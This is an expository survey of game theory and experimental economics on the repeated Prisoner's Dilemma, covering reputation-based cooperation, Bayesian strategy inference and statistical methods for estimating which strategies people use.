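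A small share of the population consists of committed players, who follow a fixed rule regardless of their payoff. Heller and Mohlin look for Nash equilibria among the other, normal players and keep those that remain as the committed share shrinks towards zero. Selten's test is similar but uses small errors instead of committed players.

### Why a few committed players matter

Economists had already found ways to sustain cooperation among strangers. Kandori and Ellison analysed one in the 1990s, in which everyone cooperates until a partner defects against them, and then defects against everyone for good. A single defection would eventually spread to the whole population, which deters anyone from defecting first. But if one person always defects, the spread has already begun. Even a player who has met only cooperators for a long time has to expect defection to reach her, so she has little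 reason to keep cooperating.

In another, from Takahashi, players see each other's records and are always indifferent between the two moves, so they are willing to cooperate more often with partners who have good records. Committed players make this indifference fail. When some people defect more than others out of habit, a bad record predicts defection. The gain from defecting then varies with the partner's record, while the later loss from having a defection on one's own record stays the same. A player can be indifferent at one partner record but not at all of them, unless *g* equals *l*.

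In offensive games, universal defection is the only equilibrium that survives if people differ at all in how often they defect, no matter how many past moves they see. Defecting gains the most against the partners most likely to cooperate, so normal players defect against those partners. Someone who always defects has the worst record, but meets no more defection than anyone else and gains from every round.

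### The combination that sustains cooperation

In defensive games, cooperation can last if people see at least two past moves. Only one pattern of behaviour supports it:

- Everyone cooperates with a partner whose record shows no defection.
- Everyone defects against a partner whose record shows two or more.
- If the record shows exactly one, some normal players defect and others cooperate.

The split in the last case is essential. If nobody punished a single defection, a player could defect very occasionally and almost never show two defections in the same sample. If everybody punished single defections, each one would provoke about *k* more, because on average *k* future partners see it. Defection would then spread through the population.

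Heller and Mohlin work through an example with *g* = 1, *l* = 3 and *k* = 2, in which the committed players toss a coin for every move. In equilibrium, one sixth of normal players punish a single defection. Two future partners see each defection, and each has a one-in-six chance of responding by defecting, which lowers the original defector's payoff from 1 to −3. A defection therefore reduces the defector's later payoffs by 2 × 1/6 × 4 = 4/3 on average. The table compares this loss with the immediate gain.

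| Defections in the partner's record | Chance that the partner defects now | Gain from defecting now | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 0 | 1 | 4/3 |
| One | 1/6 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| Two | 1/2 | 2 | 4/3 |

A partner with one past defection is a coin-tosser a third of the time and otherwise a normal player who was punishing somebody else. A partner with two is almost certainly a coin-tosser. The gain from defecting rises down the table because the game is defensive. It equals the cost at exactly one defection, where normal players are willing to either cooperate or defect.

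Payoffs also push the population towards this split. If fewer than a sixth punish single defections, those who do earn more and their share grows. If too many do, they earn less. Heller and Mohlin show that any smooth process in which more successful strategies spread leads to the equilibrium share if the starting share is below 1/*k*. The combination also resists small groups of newcomers. It works whatever rules the committed players follow, though the equilibrium share depends on those rules.

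If people see only one of a partner's past moves, those who tolerate a single defection will cooperate even with a player who always defects. Cooperation is then possible only if *g* is below 1, and only with some kinds of committed player.

The donation game is on the border between the two types. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium, and many combinations of strategies support it because the gain from defecting is the same whatever the partner does. But defection is the only evolutionarily stable outcome when people see just the partner's own moves.

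Some of these results depend on players using only the partner's record. When players can also use their own history, and see the partner's latest moves instead of a random sample, full cooperation is still impossible in offensive games. In defensive games and the donation game, a similar combination sustains full cooperation if future rounds count for enough (in the donation game, if δ is above *c*). Heller and Mohlin could not show that this combination is the only one that does.

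Experimental support is limited. Heller and Mohlin cite studies of games where *g* equals *l*, in which people saw three to six of a partner's past moves and cooperated 50 to 75 per cent of the time. In the one experiment they found with an offensive game, people saw ten past moves but cooperated only 30 to 50 per cent of the time. The difference fits the theory, but it comes from comparing separate experiments.

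### When past opponents' moves are visible too

If a record shows only Bob's moves, people cannot tell whether he defected against a cooperator or a defector. Heller and Mohlin consider three fuller records, again assuming that people see at least two past meetings.

The first shows only whether a meeting ended in conflict, meaning that at least one of the two players defected. An outsider who hears both parties complain, and cannot tell who was at fault, is in this position. A defection against a cooperator now damages both records. Let *u* be the share of normal players who punish a single conflict. Each such defection provokes about 2*ku* more, so defection dies out only if *ku* is below one half. To deter a defection in the first place, the expected later loss, *ku*(*l* + 1), must be at least *g*. The two requirements together are

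$$\frac{g}{l+1} \le ku < \frac{1}{2}$$

which is possible only if *g* < (*l* + 1)/2. In words, a lone defector must gain less than half of what the cooperating partner loses. Heller and Mohlin call such games mild and the others acute. A donation game is mild when *c* is below one half.

This record also makes cooperation possible in some offensive games. Defecting against a defector does not worsen the player's record, since the meeting counts as a conflict either way. So players have a good reason to defect against partners with bad records, even when *g* is larger than *l*.

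The second record shows both players' moves, and cooperation again requires a mild game. In an acute game, deterring defection takes so much punishment that most people seen defecting against a cooperator are normal players who were punishing someone. Mutual defection is then a worse sign than defection against a cooperator, because it usually means that at least one player was committed. But if observers hold mutual defection against people, players can't safely punish a likely defector, and cooperation can't be sustained.

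The third record shows what Bob did when his opponent cooperated, but not what he did when his opponent defected. Punishing a defector therefore never harms the punisher's reputation, and cooperation can be an equilibrium in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

| Game | Partner's moves | Conflicts | Both players' moves | Partner's moves against cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and defensive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
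| Mild and offensive | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Acute and defensive | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Acute and offensive | No | No | No | Yes |

More information can therefore make cooperation harder. In an acute and defensive game, an equilibrium that exists when players see only a partner's past moves disappears when they also see the moves of the partner's opponents. Axelrod's payoffs belong in the last row, because a lone defector gains 2 points and the partner loses 3.

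Heller and Mohlin reached this conclusion in stages. Their March 2015 draft, *Stable Observable Behavior*, reported that seeing both players' moves makes cooperation stable, even if people see only one past meeting. By July, in an early version of *Observations on Cooperation*, they had found that seeing both moves can harm cooperation. Cooperation was never stable in acute games, and in mild ones its stability depended on what kinds of mistake people made. Their November draft described the record of both players' moves as "detrimental to the stability of cooperation". In the published version, the effect depends on whether the game is mild or acute, but the result for mild games still fails if the committed players defect very often. The later drafts recommended a record showing only whether the partner had been the sole defector, while the one recommended in the published version also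 marks the meetings in which the opponent defected.

### Inferring a strategy during play

A player who meets the same partner repeatedly can build up a record of her own. The Bayesian player of Patra and colleagues does this by weighting 121 combinations of *p* and *q*, the partner's chances of cooperating after she cooperates and after she defects. If *P*ₙ is the weight of a combination before the partner's move in round *n*, the weight afterwards is

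$$P_{n+1}(p,q) = \frac{L_n(p,q)\,P_n(p,q)}{\sum L_n\,P_n}$$

where the sum runs over all the combinations and *L*ₙ is the probability of the move she has just seen. With *x* as the probability with which she herself cooperated in the round before, *L*ₙ is *px* + *q*(1 − *x*) if the partner cooperated, and 1 minus that if the partner defected.

Suppose her partner opens with C. She starts with equal weights and sets *x* to one half, so *L* is (*p* + *q*)/2. The most probable combination is now *p* = *q* = 1, so she acts as an AllC player in round 2, although that combination has a weight of only 1 in 60. She has also permanently ruled out AllD, even though AllD players, like all players in this model, open with a coin toss. If the partner then defects, eleven combinations tie as the most probable, ranging from Tit-for-Tat to its exact opposite, and she picks one at random.

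The player knows which move she made in round 1, so the partner's response should be evidence about *p* alone or *q* alone. The formula leaves out her actual move and uses only her probability of cooperating. Her belief still approaches the partner's true strategy over several hundred rounds. *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) extends the method to a setting with two resource states. The partner may behave differently in each state, so the player has to infer four probabilities.

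The basic player uses the partner's most probable *p* and *q* unchanged. The less generous player multiplies both by 1 − ν, and the more generous player multiplies the probabilities of defecting, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*, by 1 − γ. For example, if the most probable values are 0.8 and 0.3 and ν and γ are both one half, the less generous player uses 0.4 and 0.15, and the more generous player uses 0.9 and 0.65. A less generous player with ν = 1 always defects (AllD), and a more generous player with γ = 1 always cooperates (AllC).

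### When Bayesian players resist invasion

The simplification that Patra and colleagues use, in which the basic player cooperates half the time, also predicts almost exactly which residents with fixed *p* and *q* can keep her out when games are long. They can do so when

$$(p + q - 1)(p - q - c) > 0$$

The left-hand factor is positive if the residents cooperate with each other more than half the time, and so more than she does. The right-hand factor is positive if cooperating with a resident raises a player's payoff, because the player gains more from the resident's extra cooperation in return than it loses by cooperating. The residents therefore keep her out if they cooperate more than she does when cooperating raises the payoff, or less than she does when it does not.

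The less generous version has its greatest advantage against newcomers who cooperate readily, but it loses almost all of that advantage when games are long and the benefit of cooperation is ten times the cost. Under those conditions, the more generous version does best against newcomers with a high *p* and a low *q*, who reward cooperation and punish defection.

Two basic players who both open with D defect for the rest of the game, and two who both open with C keep cooperating because each concludes that the other is an AllC player. Both are wrong, since each would react to a defection, but the moves alone are enough to keep them cooperating. In Heller and Mohlin's model, strangers likewise cooperate with a partner whose record is clean without knowing whether that person punishes a single defection, punishes only after two, or decides by coin toss and happened to cooperate twice.

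The opening coin tosses produce lasting cooperation in a quarter of games between basic players and lasting defection in another quarter. The remaining half begin with one C and one D, and Patra and colleagues assume that both players then cooperate about half the time. Basic players therefore earn an average of (1 − *c*)/2 against each other. An AllD newcomer who opens with D earns nothing from a basic player, because she at once concludes that she is facing AllD. One who opens with C earns about one half. AllD therefore averages a quarter, and basic players resist it if *c* is below one half. A population of AllD players also resists basic players, because a basic player loses a little whenever her opponent's opening move misleads her.

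The same estimates give a stable mixture of Basic and AllC players when *c* is below one half. Basic players can invade by exploiting some of the AllC players, but they do worse as they become common, because they fail to cooperate fully with each other. In a finite population, however, chance eventually eliminates one of the two strategies.

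## How researchers estimate which strategies a population uses

A player can respond well to Alice by predicting only her next few moves. Estimating how many people use Tit-for-Tat is harder, because a strategy includes what a person would have done in situations they never met. The evidence comes mostly from laboratory experiments in which volunteers play the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for money. After each round, a computer continues the game with probability δ. When the game ends, everyone gets a new partner and starts again. Economists call each game a match, and a session usually contains dozens of matches.

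### Strategy frequency estimation

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette introduced a widely used method called strategy frequency estimation in 2011. The researcher lists candidate strategies, such as AllD, AllC, Tit-for-Tat and Grim. For each person and each strategy, a computer counts the rounds in which the person made the move that the strategy prescribes after the same history.

The method assumes that each person uses one strategy from the list in every match, and makes the opposite move by mistake with probability ε. Suppose that person *s* made *n*ₛ moves, and that *m*ₛₖ of them agree with strategy *k*. If *s* really uses *k*, the probability of those moves is

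$$(1-\varepsilon)^{m_{sk}}\,\varepsilon^{\,n_s-m_{sk}}$$

The researcher does not know who uses what, so the formula averages this probability over the candidates, weighting each one by its unknown share of the population, ρₖ. Adding up the logarithms for everyone gives the quantity to maximise:

$$\ln L = \sum_s \ln \sum_k \rho_k\,(1-\varepsilon)^{m_{sk}}\,\varepsilon^{\,n_s-m_{sk}}$$

The computer searches for the strategy shares and error rate that make the observed choices most probable. At these values, each strategy's share equals the average probability, across everyone in the data, that a person uses it, given that person's choices.

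Suppose Carol made 20 moves, of which 19 agree with Tit-for-Tat and 17 with Grim. If ε is 0.05, each extra agreement makes her moves 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as probable. Her record is therefore 19², or 361, times as probable under Tit-for-Tat as under Grim. If the two strategies are about equally common, she counts almost entirely as a Tit-for-Tat player.

### Records that fit several strategies

Now suppose that Carol and her partner cooperated in all ten rounds of a match. Tit-for-Tat, Grim and AllC would all cooperate in every round of this match, so her moves have probability (1 − ε)¹⁰ under each of them. Under AllD the probability is only ε¹⁰. If everyone's record looks like hers, the total is highest when AllD has a share of zero, and it is the same however the population is divided among the other three. A computer will still report a share for each of the three, but those shares depend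 on where its search began.

Real data usually contain some defections, and the replies of the people who faced them determine the estimate for everyone else. In a group of 100 people, for example, 60 might have seen only mutual cooperation. The other 40 have faced defections, and their replies identify 20 as Tit-for-Tat players, 10 as Grim players and 10 as AllC players. If errors are very rare, the method divides the 60 in the same proportions as the 40, so it estimates 50 per cent Tit-for-Tat, 25 per cent Grim and 25 per cent AllC. If all 60 were AllC players, the true share of AllC would be 70 per cent.

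Random matching makes such an extreme error unlikely, because chance largely decides who meets a defector. But if the error did occur, researchers could not detect it from the 60 people's moves.

### Comparing the estimates with people's own plans

To test the method, researchers need to know which strategies people are using. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, therefore asked them. Their sessions had three parts:

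1. For 20 minutes, people played matches in the usual way.
2. They then wrote a plan by answering five questions: what to choose in round 1, and what to choose after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. For another 20 minutes they went on choosing their moves by hand. After each match, the screen showed what the plan would have done, and they could revise it.
3. The plan played 15 matches for them, and they could no longer change it.

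Points were worth the same amount of money in the last part as before, so participants had a reason to write a plan they would be happy to follow. They saw the moves labeled 1 and 2 rather than cooperation and defection.

A player who defected against a cooperator scored 50 points, and the cooperator scored 12. Two defectors scored 25 each, and two cooperators scored 32 or 48 each, depending on the treatment. The continuation probability δ was 1/2, 3/4 or 9/10, so matches lasted 2, 4 or 10 rounds on average. Against a Grim player, steady cooperation earns at least as many points on average as defection if δ is at least 0.72 when mutual cooperation scores 32, and at least 0.08 when it scores 48.

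The table gives the percentage of people whose final plan matched each strategy exactly.

| δ | Points for mutual cooperation | People | AllD | Tit-for-Tat | Grim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | 50 | 58 | 6 | 6 |
| 1/2 | 48 | 56 | 32 | 13 | 36 |
| 3/4 | 32 | 44 | 41 | 11 | 5 |
| 3/4 | 48 | 46 | 9 | 33 | 39 |
| 9/10 | 32 | 50 | 14 | 42 | 12 |

AllD, Grim and Tit-for-Tat together account for between 57 and 80 per cent of people in each treatment. AllD is most common where Grim could not sustain cooperation. When mutual cooperation was worth 32 points, longer matches increased the share of people using Tit-for-Tat more than the share using Grim.

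In another version, people could either answer the five questions or pick a ready-made plan from a menu that included strategies with longer memories. Dal Bó and Fréchette list the choices for four treatments, and in each, fewer than one in five people picked a plan that the five questions could not express. Across both versions, only five of 372 people chose the standard form of Win-Stay-Lose-Shift, which does well in the evolutionary models.

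Dal Bó and Fréchette then estimated the shares from the moves that people had made by hand, using five candidate strategies. In the table, the percentage from the plans is to the left of each arrow and the estimate is to the right. The table covers a restricted sample, so the shares from the plans differ slightly from those above.

| Treatment | AllD | Tit-for-Tat | Grim | AllC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
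| δ = 1/2, 48 points | 29 → 27 | 22 → 13 | 42 → 48 | 4 → 6 |
| δ = 3/4, 32 points | 59 → 48 | 12 → 13 | 13 → 10 | 2 → 0 |
| δ = 3/4, 48 points | 14 → 15 | 36 → 13 | 41 → 56 | 9 → 17 |
| δ = 9/10, 32 points | 18 → 23 | 50 → 50 | 22 → 11 | 2 → 9 |

In the remaining treatment, the estimate for AllD was 76 per cent and the share from the plans was 73 per cent. The method therefore distinguishes defectors from cooperators fairly well. It has more trouble distinguishing between kinds of cooperator, and its largest error was in the treatment with the most cooperation, where 77 per cent of moves in the second part were cooperative. It found only a third of the Tit-for-Tat players in that treatment and attributed most of the rest to Grim and AllC.

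The amount of data does not explain this. That treatment had 2,320 moves, while the treatment with δ = 9/10 had 2,152 and produced exactly the right figure for Tit-for-Tat. But matches were longer with δ = 9/10, and people cooperated only about half the time, so far more of their moves came after a defection.

Defecting strategies are similarly hard to tell apart. Suspicious Tit-for-Tat, the fifth candidate, looks like AllD when it meets another defector. In the treatment with δ = 3/4 and 32 points, where only 21 per cent of moves were cooperative, the estimated share of Suspicious Tit-for-Tat was 28 per cent, but its share in the plans was 13 per cent. The estimate for AllD was too low by almost as much.

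Asking for a plan could change how people play. When Dal Bó and Fréchette combined these sessions with their 2011 data, asking changed the overall cooperation rate by at most about four percentage points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Comparisons within the new sessions showed increases of up to ten points in cooperation, but by then people also had more experience.

Later experiments have made elicitation less independent of estimation. In *Identifying level-$k$ reasoning in repeated games* (2026), participants choose from a menu of ten strategies and state their beliefs about what others choose. The menu includes the eight strategies that an earlier study estimated from moves to be the most common. Participants can confirm that they like these strategies, but they cannot reveal one that the estimation missed.

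### When the list is wrong

If the list omits a strategy that people use, the method assigns those people to the listed strategy that matches most of their moves and treats the remaining moves as mistakes. Without Grim on the list, most Grim players would count as Tit-for-Tat players, since the two differ only after a player has defected against a cooperator. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that a missing strategy's share goes to a related one.

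Adding a strategy that nobody uses does less harm. Giving it weight means giving less to candidates that fit better, so its estimated share stays close to zero if the data are sufficient to distinguish it from the others. Otherwise, it may be assigned some of the share that belongs to a strategy people do use. Anwar and Georgalos knew of a list of 24 strategies but reported results for a few common ones, because their matches were short and a long list risked fitting noise.

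Their results depend on distinguishing the strategies that are hardest to tell apart. Among people who played against GPT-5.2, Grim had a share of 55.6 per cent when messages were possible only before the match. When messages were possible before every round, Grim's share was 43.2 points lower and AllC reached 40.1 per cent. But messaging before every round also left few rounds after a defection, and only those rounds can distinguish Grim from AllC.

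Researchers can also miss real behaviour if they consider only short-memory strategies. Rosokha and Romero (2017), in *Constructing Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, let people build their own strategies for matches that lasted 20 rounds on average. Most resembled Tit-for-Tat, Grim or AllD, but some also depended on events more than one round back. This dependence caused cooperation to fall over the course of a match, and the researchers warn that the usual estimation may overlook it.

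The method also simplifies by assuming that everyone errs at the same rate. Suppose that one candidate strategy agrees with 16 of a careless player's 20 moves and another agrees with 14. With a shared error rate of 0.05, the player's moves are 361 times as likely under the first strategy as under the second. If this player actually errs a quarter of the time, the correct ratio is only 9. Bland (2025), in *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method*, extends the method to let error rates differ between people.

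### Do people randomise?

Researchers using different lists of candidate strategies have drawn opposite conclusions from the same data. For one treatment of the 2011 experiment, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of people used Tit-for-Tat. Breitmoser (2015), in *Cooperation, but No Reciprocity*, allowed for strategies that randomise and put 90 per cent of the same people in a category he calls Semi-Grim.

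A Semi-Grim player usually cooperates after mutual cooperation, usually defects after mutual defection and randomises after a round in which only one player cooperated. A typical version cooperates with probability 0.9 after mutual cooperation, 0.3 after a mismatched round and 0.1 after mutual defection. Such a player doesn't reciprocate, because after a mismatched round she is equally likely to cooperate whichever player defected.

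Backhaus and Breitmoser (2022), in *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the idea on data from 12 experiments with more than 1,900 people and almost 145,000 decisions. In the second halves of sessions, people cooperated 97 per cent of the time after both players had cooperated, 38 per cent after they had defected and their partner had cooperated, 33 per cent after they had cooperated and their partner had defected, and 4 per cent after both had defected.

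The 33 per cent is hard to explain with the popular pure strategies, which never randomise. AllD, Grim, Tit-for-Tat and Win-Stay-Lose-Shift all defect after being exploited. AllC would cooperate, but few people seem to use it. The average could still come from a minority who always cooperate after being exploited and a majority who never do, so Backhaus and Breitmoser looked at individuals. Of the 448 people who had been exploited at least five times in the second halves, only 141 gave replies that differed significantly from tossing a coin.

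That test is weak for people with few observations. Someone exploited exactly five times counts as different from a coin flip only if all five replies are the same. A Tit-for-Tat player who slips once in ten moves would fail the test 41 per cent of the time. Still, 69 per cent of people failed, more than would be expected from occasional slips.

Backhaus and Breitmoser also searched for the combination of pure strategies that best fitted the moves in each treatment. A simple model with three types of player fitted significantly better. One type nearly always defects. The other two, which they call strong and cautious cooperators, both play Semi-Grim strategies and differ mainly in how often they cooperate in round 1. The game's payoffs and length affected how many people belonged to each type, but had little effect on how each type played after round 1.

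Semi-Grim's better fit does not prove that people randomise on purpose. The models with pure strategies assume that errors are equally likely in every situation, whereas Semi-Grim allows play to be steady after mutual cooperation but erratic after a round in which only one player cooperated. If Tit-for-Tat players make more mistakes after such rounds, Semi-Grim will fit better. Backhaus and Breitmoser regard randomisation as the best description available to an outside observer, and accept that people may experience each choice as deliberate.

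Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, asked participants directly for their strategies. Each participant set the probability of cooperating, from 0 to 100 per cent, in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round, which allows about 10 billion strategies. Of 158 volunteers, 124 passed a quiz on the rules and played 60 matches that lasted 20 rounds on average. They chose their own moves in the first ten matches and could override their strategy in the next ten. The strategy played the last 40 matches without them, and they could edit it only after the first 20 of these.

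In the last block, 83 people used a strategy that randomised somewhere, and 39 used a pure one. The other two people used strategies that randomised only in situations that could not arise. Of the 39 pure strategies, 37 were Tit-for-Tat, Grim or AllD. A common randomised strategy was a softened Tit-for-Tat, most typically [0.95, 0.25, 0.60, 0.10]. Unlike Semi-Grim, it cooperates more readily after exploiting a partner than after being exploited.

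None of the 124 people in Romero and Rosokha's study built a Semi-Grim strategy, and the researchers could classify only 10 as Semi-Grim players even when they allowed deviations of up to 25 percentage points. Yet when they analysed the moves that these people's strategies produced, using the six candidates from Breitmoser's paper, they estimated Semi-Grim's share at 35 per cent.

They traced the error by checking which people the estimation had put in that category. The category included one person whose strategy was exactly Grim, one close to Tit-for-Tat and one close to AllD. About 80 per cent of rounds followed mutual cooperation or mutual defection, after which Semi-Grim plays the same move as Grim and Tit-for-Tat. Semi-Grim's adjustable probability is then fitted to the few rounds that followed mismatched moves. Breitmoser's candidate strategies also ignore the opening move, so one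 category can include both people who open with C and people who open with D.

With a list of 20 pure strategies, the estimation correctly ranked Tit-for-Tat, Grim and AllD as the most common. But it overestimated the share of Tit-for-Tat, apparently because it counted softened versions of the strategy as Tit-for-Tat. Researchers who use only pure strategies can therefore miss randomisation. Using a list that allows randomised strategies can lead them to infer one that nobody uses.

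Backhaus and Breitmoser reply that the analysis assigned Semi-Grim to people whose real strategies were missing from the list. They simulated populations of 50 players, each making 20 moves after round 1, who followed pure strategies in the proportions that earlier studies had estimated. The analysis misclassified these populations as Semi-Grim less than 2 per cent of the time. This shows that Semi-Grim is not an artefact of small samples if people use the standard pure strategies, but the simulations did not test a population like Romero and Rosokha's, where most people use something else.

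They also argue that eliciting strategies changes behaviour. A strategy that plays 20 matches spreads its risk, so people may accept gambles that they would refuse in a single round. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, cooperation after being exploited fell from 35 per cent when people chose each move to 17 per cent in the first block of automatic play and 12 per cent in the second. Romero and Rosokha agree that incentives may have contributed, but also mention learning and the extra thought that writing a strategy requires. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

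Both sides agree that many people don't follow pure strategies exactly. One reason may be the problem Carol faces. Romero and Rosokha point out that players can tell cooperative opponents apart by adding noise to their own moves.

### Grouping people without a list

Researchers can also start from the moves, group people who behave alike, and then interpret each group. This approach assumes that people with similar records use similar strategies.

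Clustering people by their behaviour can produce groups where none exist. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each tossed a fair coin four times, then used a standard clustering program to group them by their share of heads. In every run the program found at least three groups, including one with about 15 per cent heads and one with about 85 per cent. Estimates of real players' strategies can have the same problem. People rarely experience rounds in which one player cooperates and the other defects, so estimates of how they respond to such rounds often rest on only about four observations per person. Heller and Tubul (2023), in *Strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma*, found five clusters in experimental data. According to Backhaus and Breitmoser, one of these was AllD and the rest were closer to Semi-Grim than to any pure strategy.

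For *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) collected longer records. Their participants in Brussels played 100 rounds without knowing how many there would be. In one treatment, 92 people kept the same partner throughout, and in the other, 96 people changed partners every round. They always saw their current partner's previous move, even if it had been made against somebody else.

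The researchers first grouped people by how often they had experienced each of the four outcomes, then divided each group by how often its members cooperated after each outcome. This gave 8 subgroups when partners were fixed and 11 when they changed. Grouping by experience first let them compare people who had faced the same circumstances. Two Tit-for-Tat players can land in different groups if one met a cooperator and the other a defector, so the number of subgroups does not equal the number of strategies.

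They then fitted a hidden Markov model to each subgroup. Such a model assumes that each person is always in one of several hidden states, that each state produces certain kinds of behaviour with fixed probabilities, and that people sometimes move between states. In this version, people could not return to an earlier state. Each state's probabilities describe pairs of a situation and a reply, such as "exploited, then defected". A low probability can therefore mean either that a person in that state rarely replies in that way or that the situation rarely arises. Comparing the probabilities of both replies to the same situation shows how the person tends to reply.

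Among people who had fixed partners and mostly cooperated, one subgroup resembled Tit-for-Tat and another Win-Stay-Lose-Shift. The two subgroups behaved differently only in the first 25 rounds, after which both cooperated almost constantly. Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that people spend those rounds learning the game. The evidence that distinguishes the two strategies therefore comes from rounds when people may not yet have settled on one.

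### Replacing the list with a prior

Bayesian methods can consider far more strategies than a researcher could list. They give every strategy in a large family a prior probability and update these probabilities from the observed moves. In an early example, Engle-Warnick, McCausland and Miller (2004), in *The Ghost in the Machine*, inferred two types of strategy from the moves in a set of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments. Kleiman-Weiner, Tenenbaum and Zhou (2018), in *Non-parametric Bayesian inference of strategies in repeated games*, extended the approach, without fixing the possibilities in advance, to finite automata, the lists of internal states that García and van Veelen used in their simulations.

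The result now depends on the prior, as it did on the list before. If Carol's record contains only mutual cooperation, it does not change the relative probabilities of AllC, Tit-for-Tat and Grim. AllC needs one internal state, and the other two need at least two. With a prior that favours simple automata, researchers would therefore classify Carol as an unconditional cooperator, although she has never had to respond to a defection.

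Other researchers use language models to propose the candidate strategies. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) describes ROTE, in which a language model reads a record of behaviour and writes short Python programs that might have produced it. ROTE assigns probability 1 − ε to the action a program predicts and divides ε among the other actions. When there are only two moves, this is the same error model as in strategy frequency estimation. But the language model supplies the candidates, so the result depends on whether it proposes something close to the real rule. The programs are deterministic, so ROTE can represent a person who randomises only as one who makes errors.

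*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) uses AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly writes and improves programs. The researchers fit each program's parameters to some of one person's moves, then score the program on how well it reproduces that person's other moves and how easily a scientist could understand it. Testing on separate moves guards against fitting noise, but if those moves were made in the same situations, a program can score well and still be wrong about what the person would do in other situations.

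### People who change strategy

Strategy frequency estimation assumes that a person's strategy stays the same throughout the data. Suppose Carol always plays against cooperators. She defects for 49 rounds, then decides cooperation is better and cooperates for 51. AllD matches 49 of her moves and Tit-for-Tat matches 51, so at an error rate of 0.05 the method favours Tit-for-Tat by 361 to 1. It treats her first 49 moves as mistakes, which also raises the estimated error rate for everybody else.

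People change their strategies during an experiment, so an estimate from early matches could differ from one made later in the same session. In Romero and Rosokha's experiment, 67 of the 84 people whose strategies contained some randomness in the first block of automatic play edited them before the second, compared with 8 of the 38 whose strategies had none. Twice as many edits reduced randomness as increased it. Assuming that everyone learns in the same way, Romero and Rosokha projected that about 30 per cent of people would end up at each of Tit-for-Tat, Grim and behaviour equivalent to AllD.

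The simplest remedy is to leave out the early matches, but this discards many of the rounds in which cooperation broke down and people showed how they respond. Backhaus and Breitmoser instead used models that let people change strategy between matches. In one version, a person draws a strategy at random for each match. In another, the next strategy depends on the last one, which requires estimating up to 20 switching probabilities for five candidate strategies. They wanted to give pure strategies the best possible chance, but the model with two Semi-Grim types still fitted better.

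Allowing people to switch strategies between matches overstates how well pure strategies explain their play, because almost any rule fits a short match. Romero and Rosokha found that play in 64 per cent of their matches was identical to what one of five pure strategies would have done, although two thirds of their participants ended up with strategies that randomised. Play that fits some pure strategy in each match is therefore weak evidence that people choose among pure strategies.

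Hausladen, Engel and Schubert (2026), in *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study the changes themselves. They analysed 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for groups in which each member decides how much to contribute to a shared fund. Earlier studies had left 16 to 32 per cent of people in a catch-all category such as "confused" or "other".

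The researchers first grouped people by the shape of their contributions over time. Their method stretches and compresses the time axis to line up turning points, so it can match two people whom a standard comparison would separate because one stopped contributing in round 4 and the other in round 7. It also takes into account what the rest of each person's group contributed.

Hausladen and colleagues then applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from people's choices the rewards that would explain them. Their model assumes that people learn the value of each action from experience, and that at any moment they intend either to cooperate or to defect, with rewards that depend on the intention. They found the familiar free riders and steady cooperators. They also classified 21.4 per cent of people as "Switchers", who often reverse their intentions and whose brief defections often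 end without the group changing its rules. They conclude that patience with a defector can prevent a needless breakdown of cooperation.

However, intentions cannot be observed either. Under the model, a person's behaviour can look like a switch from one intention to the other, but a fixed rule with a long memory could produce the same contributions.

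## What people infer and copy in experiments

An imitator in an evolutionary model must infer a strategy from observed moves, as a researcher does, but without statistical tools. Cusson and Engle-Warnick (2013), in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, gave volunteers the researcher's task to see which rules they would come up with.

### Inferring a rule from a record

Each of 46 people studied nine records of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. For each record, they drew the rule they thought had most likely produced one player's moves. They drew it as a finite automaton with up to five states, choosing a move for each state and drawing an arrow to the next state for each move the opponent could make. The five-state limit stopped them from simply listing the ten moves. At the end, the researchers picked one record at random, paid $2 for every round that the person's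 automaton got right, and added $5 if someone else in the room had drawn the same automaton.

Cusson and Engle-Warnick based the records on seven well-known rules. Two were counting rules, which cooperate for three or four rounds and then always defect, whatever the opponent does.

| What the player did | Rules among the seven that fit | People who drew each, out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated throughout | AllC | 40 |
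| Defected throughout | AllD | 39 |
| Opened with C, then copied the opponent | Tit-for-Tat | 23 |
| Opened with D, then copied the opponent | Suspicious Tit-for-Tat | 24 |
| Cooperated for three rounds, then defected | Count three | 17 |
| Cooperated for four rounds, then defected | Grim, count four | 23, 4 |
| The same, against an opponent who never returned to cooperation | Grim, Tit-for-Tat, count four | 21, 11, 1 |
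| Cooperated for five rounds, then defected | Grim, Tit-for-Tat | 18, 12 |
| One move that no rule explains | Grim, Tit-for-Tat, count four (one mistake each) | 7, 6, 0 |

Most people recognised a player who always did the same thing, and about half recognised one who copied the opponent. When several rules fitted what they had seen, people preferred those that punish defection, especially Grim. When only Grim and Tit-for-Tat fitted, more people chose Grim, but the difference could be due to chance.

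Some people inferred punishment even when the record contradicted it. In the count-three record, the player defected before the opponent ever had, yet 12 people drew Grim, which gets that round wrong. The payment scheme may partly explain this. A wrong round cost $2 and matching someone else's drawing earned $5, so people could earn more by drawing the rule they expected others to draw.

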